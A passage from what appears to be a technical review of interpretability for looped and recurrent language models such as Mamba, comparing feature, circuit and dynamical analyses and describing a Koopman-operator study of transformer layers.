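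They confirmed this account by activation patching, which replaces part of a network's state with the corresponding part from another run. Patching caused damage only at later positions in the list, and positions that already had their final answer were unaffected by changes earlier in the list. The boundary between affected and unaffected positions moved at the speed they had measured. How far a network got with lists of the training length predicted its accuracy on longer lists better than any measure of convergence did.

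For some networks, the right answer wasn't a lasting attractor. In one group of these networks, accuracy on lists of 32 items peaked at 97% after 16 loops and fell to 78% after 48. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) lists two choices that shape a looped model's fixed points: which loop counts are scored during training, and how the input enters each loop.

Earlier work had found that ordinary transformers learn parallel shortcuts on such tasks. So reusing one block seems to favour a step-by-step algorithm, which is arguably easier for a person to follow. However, Zhang and colleagues tested only networks with at most 25 million parameters, not large looped language models.

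### Recurrent language models

Mamba and RWKV are language models that replace standard attention with a state of fixed size, which they update at every token. In simplified form, one number in the state of a Mamba layer follows

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the layer's input and the model computes $a_t$ (between 0 and 1) and $b_t$ from that input. For a given series of inputs, this rule is exactly linear in the state, so we can calculate how long a memory lasts without any approximation. A memory with $a_t = 0.99$ fades over about 100 tokens, but a single token with $a_t = 0.1$ removes 90% of what is left.

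If the input never changes, this rule is contracting, and the state converges to $bu/(1-a)$. Once the first layer settles, the next layer receives a constant input and settles too, and so on through the remaining layers. In principle, a Mamba model that receives the same token forever therefore has only one fixed point. The search for fixed points that found eight stored memories in a small recurrent network would find almost nothing here. This model retains information because its states decay slowly and its inputs control what it discards.

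Researchers have mostly studied recurrent language models with methods from work on transformers. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) reproduced three well-known transformer findings in these models. People can steer the models by adding a vector to their activations, read provisional predictions from their middle layers, and recover correct answers from models trained to give wrong ones. None of these methods requires fixed points. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still treats as open questions how recurrent models store information in their states and how to trace causes from one update to the next.

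*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) partly answers this question for a simple task, in which a model reads pairs of keys and values and later must return the value for a given key. The trained model's raw state has no obvious meaning, but projecting it onto the vocabulary produced a readable table of which value belongs to which key. The researchers also found that the model builds this table with an early step that shifts the keys by one position, so that each key lines up with the value after it. This explanation depends on what the state represents, which the researchers could not have learned from the decay rates alone.

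Circuits in these models can be ambiguous. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, examined heads in Mamba-2 that respond strongly to boundary tokens such as line breaks. Disabling a second, almost entirely different set of very active heads had at least as large an effect as disabling these, so the first set cannot be assumed to be the circuit that handles such tokens. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) compares circuits in Mamba with circuits in transformers. It reports a similarity of 0.78 for their activations but only 0.23 for their functions, so similar activations are weak evidence of similar function.

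### Features, circuits and trajectories

Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice between neurons, features, circuits and dynamics as a hypothesis about where the explanation lies. Evidence at one level can then show that another level would explain the behaviour better. The three approaches that matter most here start from different units and answer different questions:

| | Features | Circuits | Dynamics |
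|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | a meaningful quantity in the activations | a set of parts and their connections | trajectories, fixed points and growth rates |
| Question | what information is present? | which parts produce a behaviour? | what lasts, what fades and when does the computation finish? |
| Intervention | add or remove a feature | disable parts or patch their activity | move the state and follow its path |
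| Often left out | how the information changes | how long a result lasts | what the states stand for |

These approaches overlap in practice. Zhang and colleagues used patching, a standard tool of circuit research, to test a claim about trajectories. *Chaos in reason* (2026) combines measures of chaos in a language model with the Jacobians of its attention and feed-forward parts. It presents the chaos measures as a complement to circuit analysis because they describe the whole model's behaviour.

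The same standards of evidence apply to all three. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, illustrate them with a model that refuses some requests. Showing that a pattern of activity predicts refusal doesn't show that it causes refusal. If changing the pattern changes how often the model refuses, we know the effect of that change on the prompts we tested, but not whether other mechanisms are involved or whether the change would work on new prompts. By these standards, a plot of trajectories through the layers only shows a pattern. Moving the state, as Fernando and Guitchounts did, supports a claim about the effect of those particular moves.

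None of the three approaches reliably gives a unique answer. Sparse autoencoders trained from different random starts find different features, two sets of attention heads can look equally important, and networks trained on the same task can have different dynamics. Interventions can also mislead. Hu and colleagues cite work in which other parts of a transformer partly compensated after researchers disabled some attention heads. This self-repair is a problem for circuit analysis because it makes a head look less important than it is. Dynamical analysis treats it as a form of stability that needs explaining.

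### The nearest thing to a direct comparison

Nobody seems to have published a study that applies dynamical analysis and circuit analysis to the same network and task and then compares how well each predicts new interventions. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, come closest. They treat a transformer's layers as steps in time, with the contributions of other tokens as outside inputs, and describe the steps with a Koopman operator. This technique looks for functions of the state that change linearly even when the state itself does not. Consider the rule

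$$x_{l+1} = 0.5x_l, \qquad y_{l+1} = 0.8y_l + x_l^2.$$

The system is nonlinear because of the $x^2$ term, but the three quantities $x$, $y$ and $x^2$ follow a linear rule with eigenvalues 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. These eigenvalues stay the same if we describe the system with different combinations of the three quantities. Dhor and Chen wanted a result of this kind for transformers because it would be a property of the model, not of the method used to find it.

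They proved that, under certain assumptions, the error in the estimated eigenvalues shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$ for $M$ samples. In Qwen3-8B-Base, one of the three language models they tested, the error shrank at almost exactly this rate. They also studied a task with a well-known circuit, completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". On this task, they tested how well different directions in the state predict the effects of disabling parts of the model. The directions from the Koopman analysis predicted these effects better than random directions but worse than principal components, although this gap narrowed as the distance between layers grew.

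Dhor and Chen conclude that the eigenvalues are a reliable fingerprint of a model but "not a legible decomposition". Their comparison was with principal components, which aren't circuits either, so it doesn't show that circuits explain the task better. Their test for shared structure also classed two copies of one architecture, trained from different random starts, as distinct, which limits the fingerprint's practical use.
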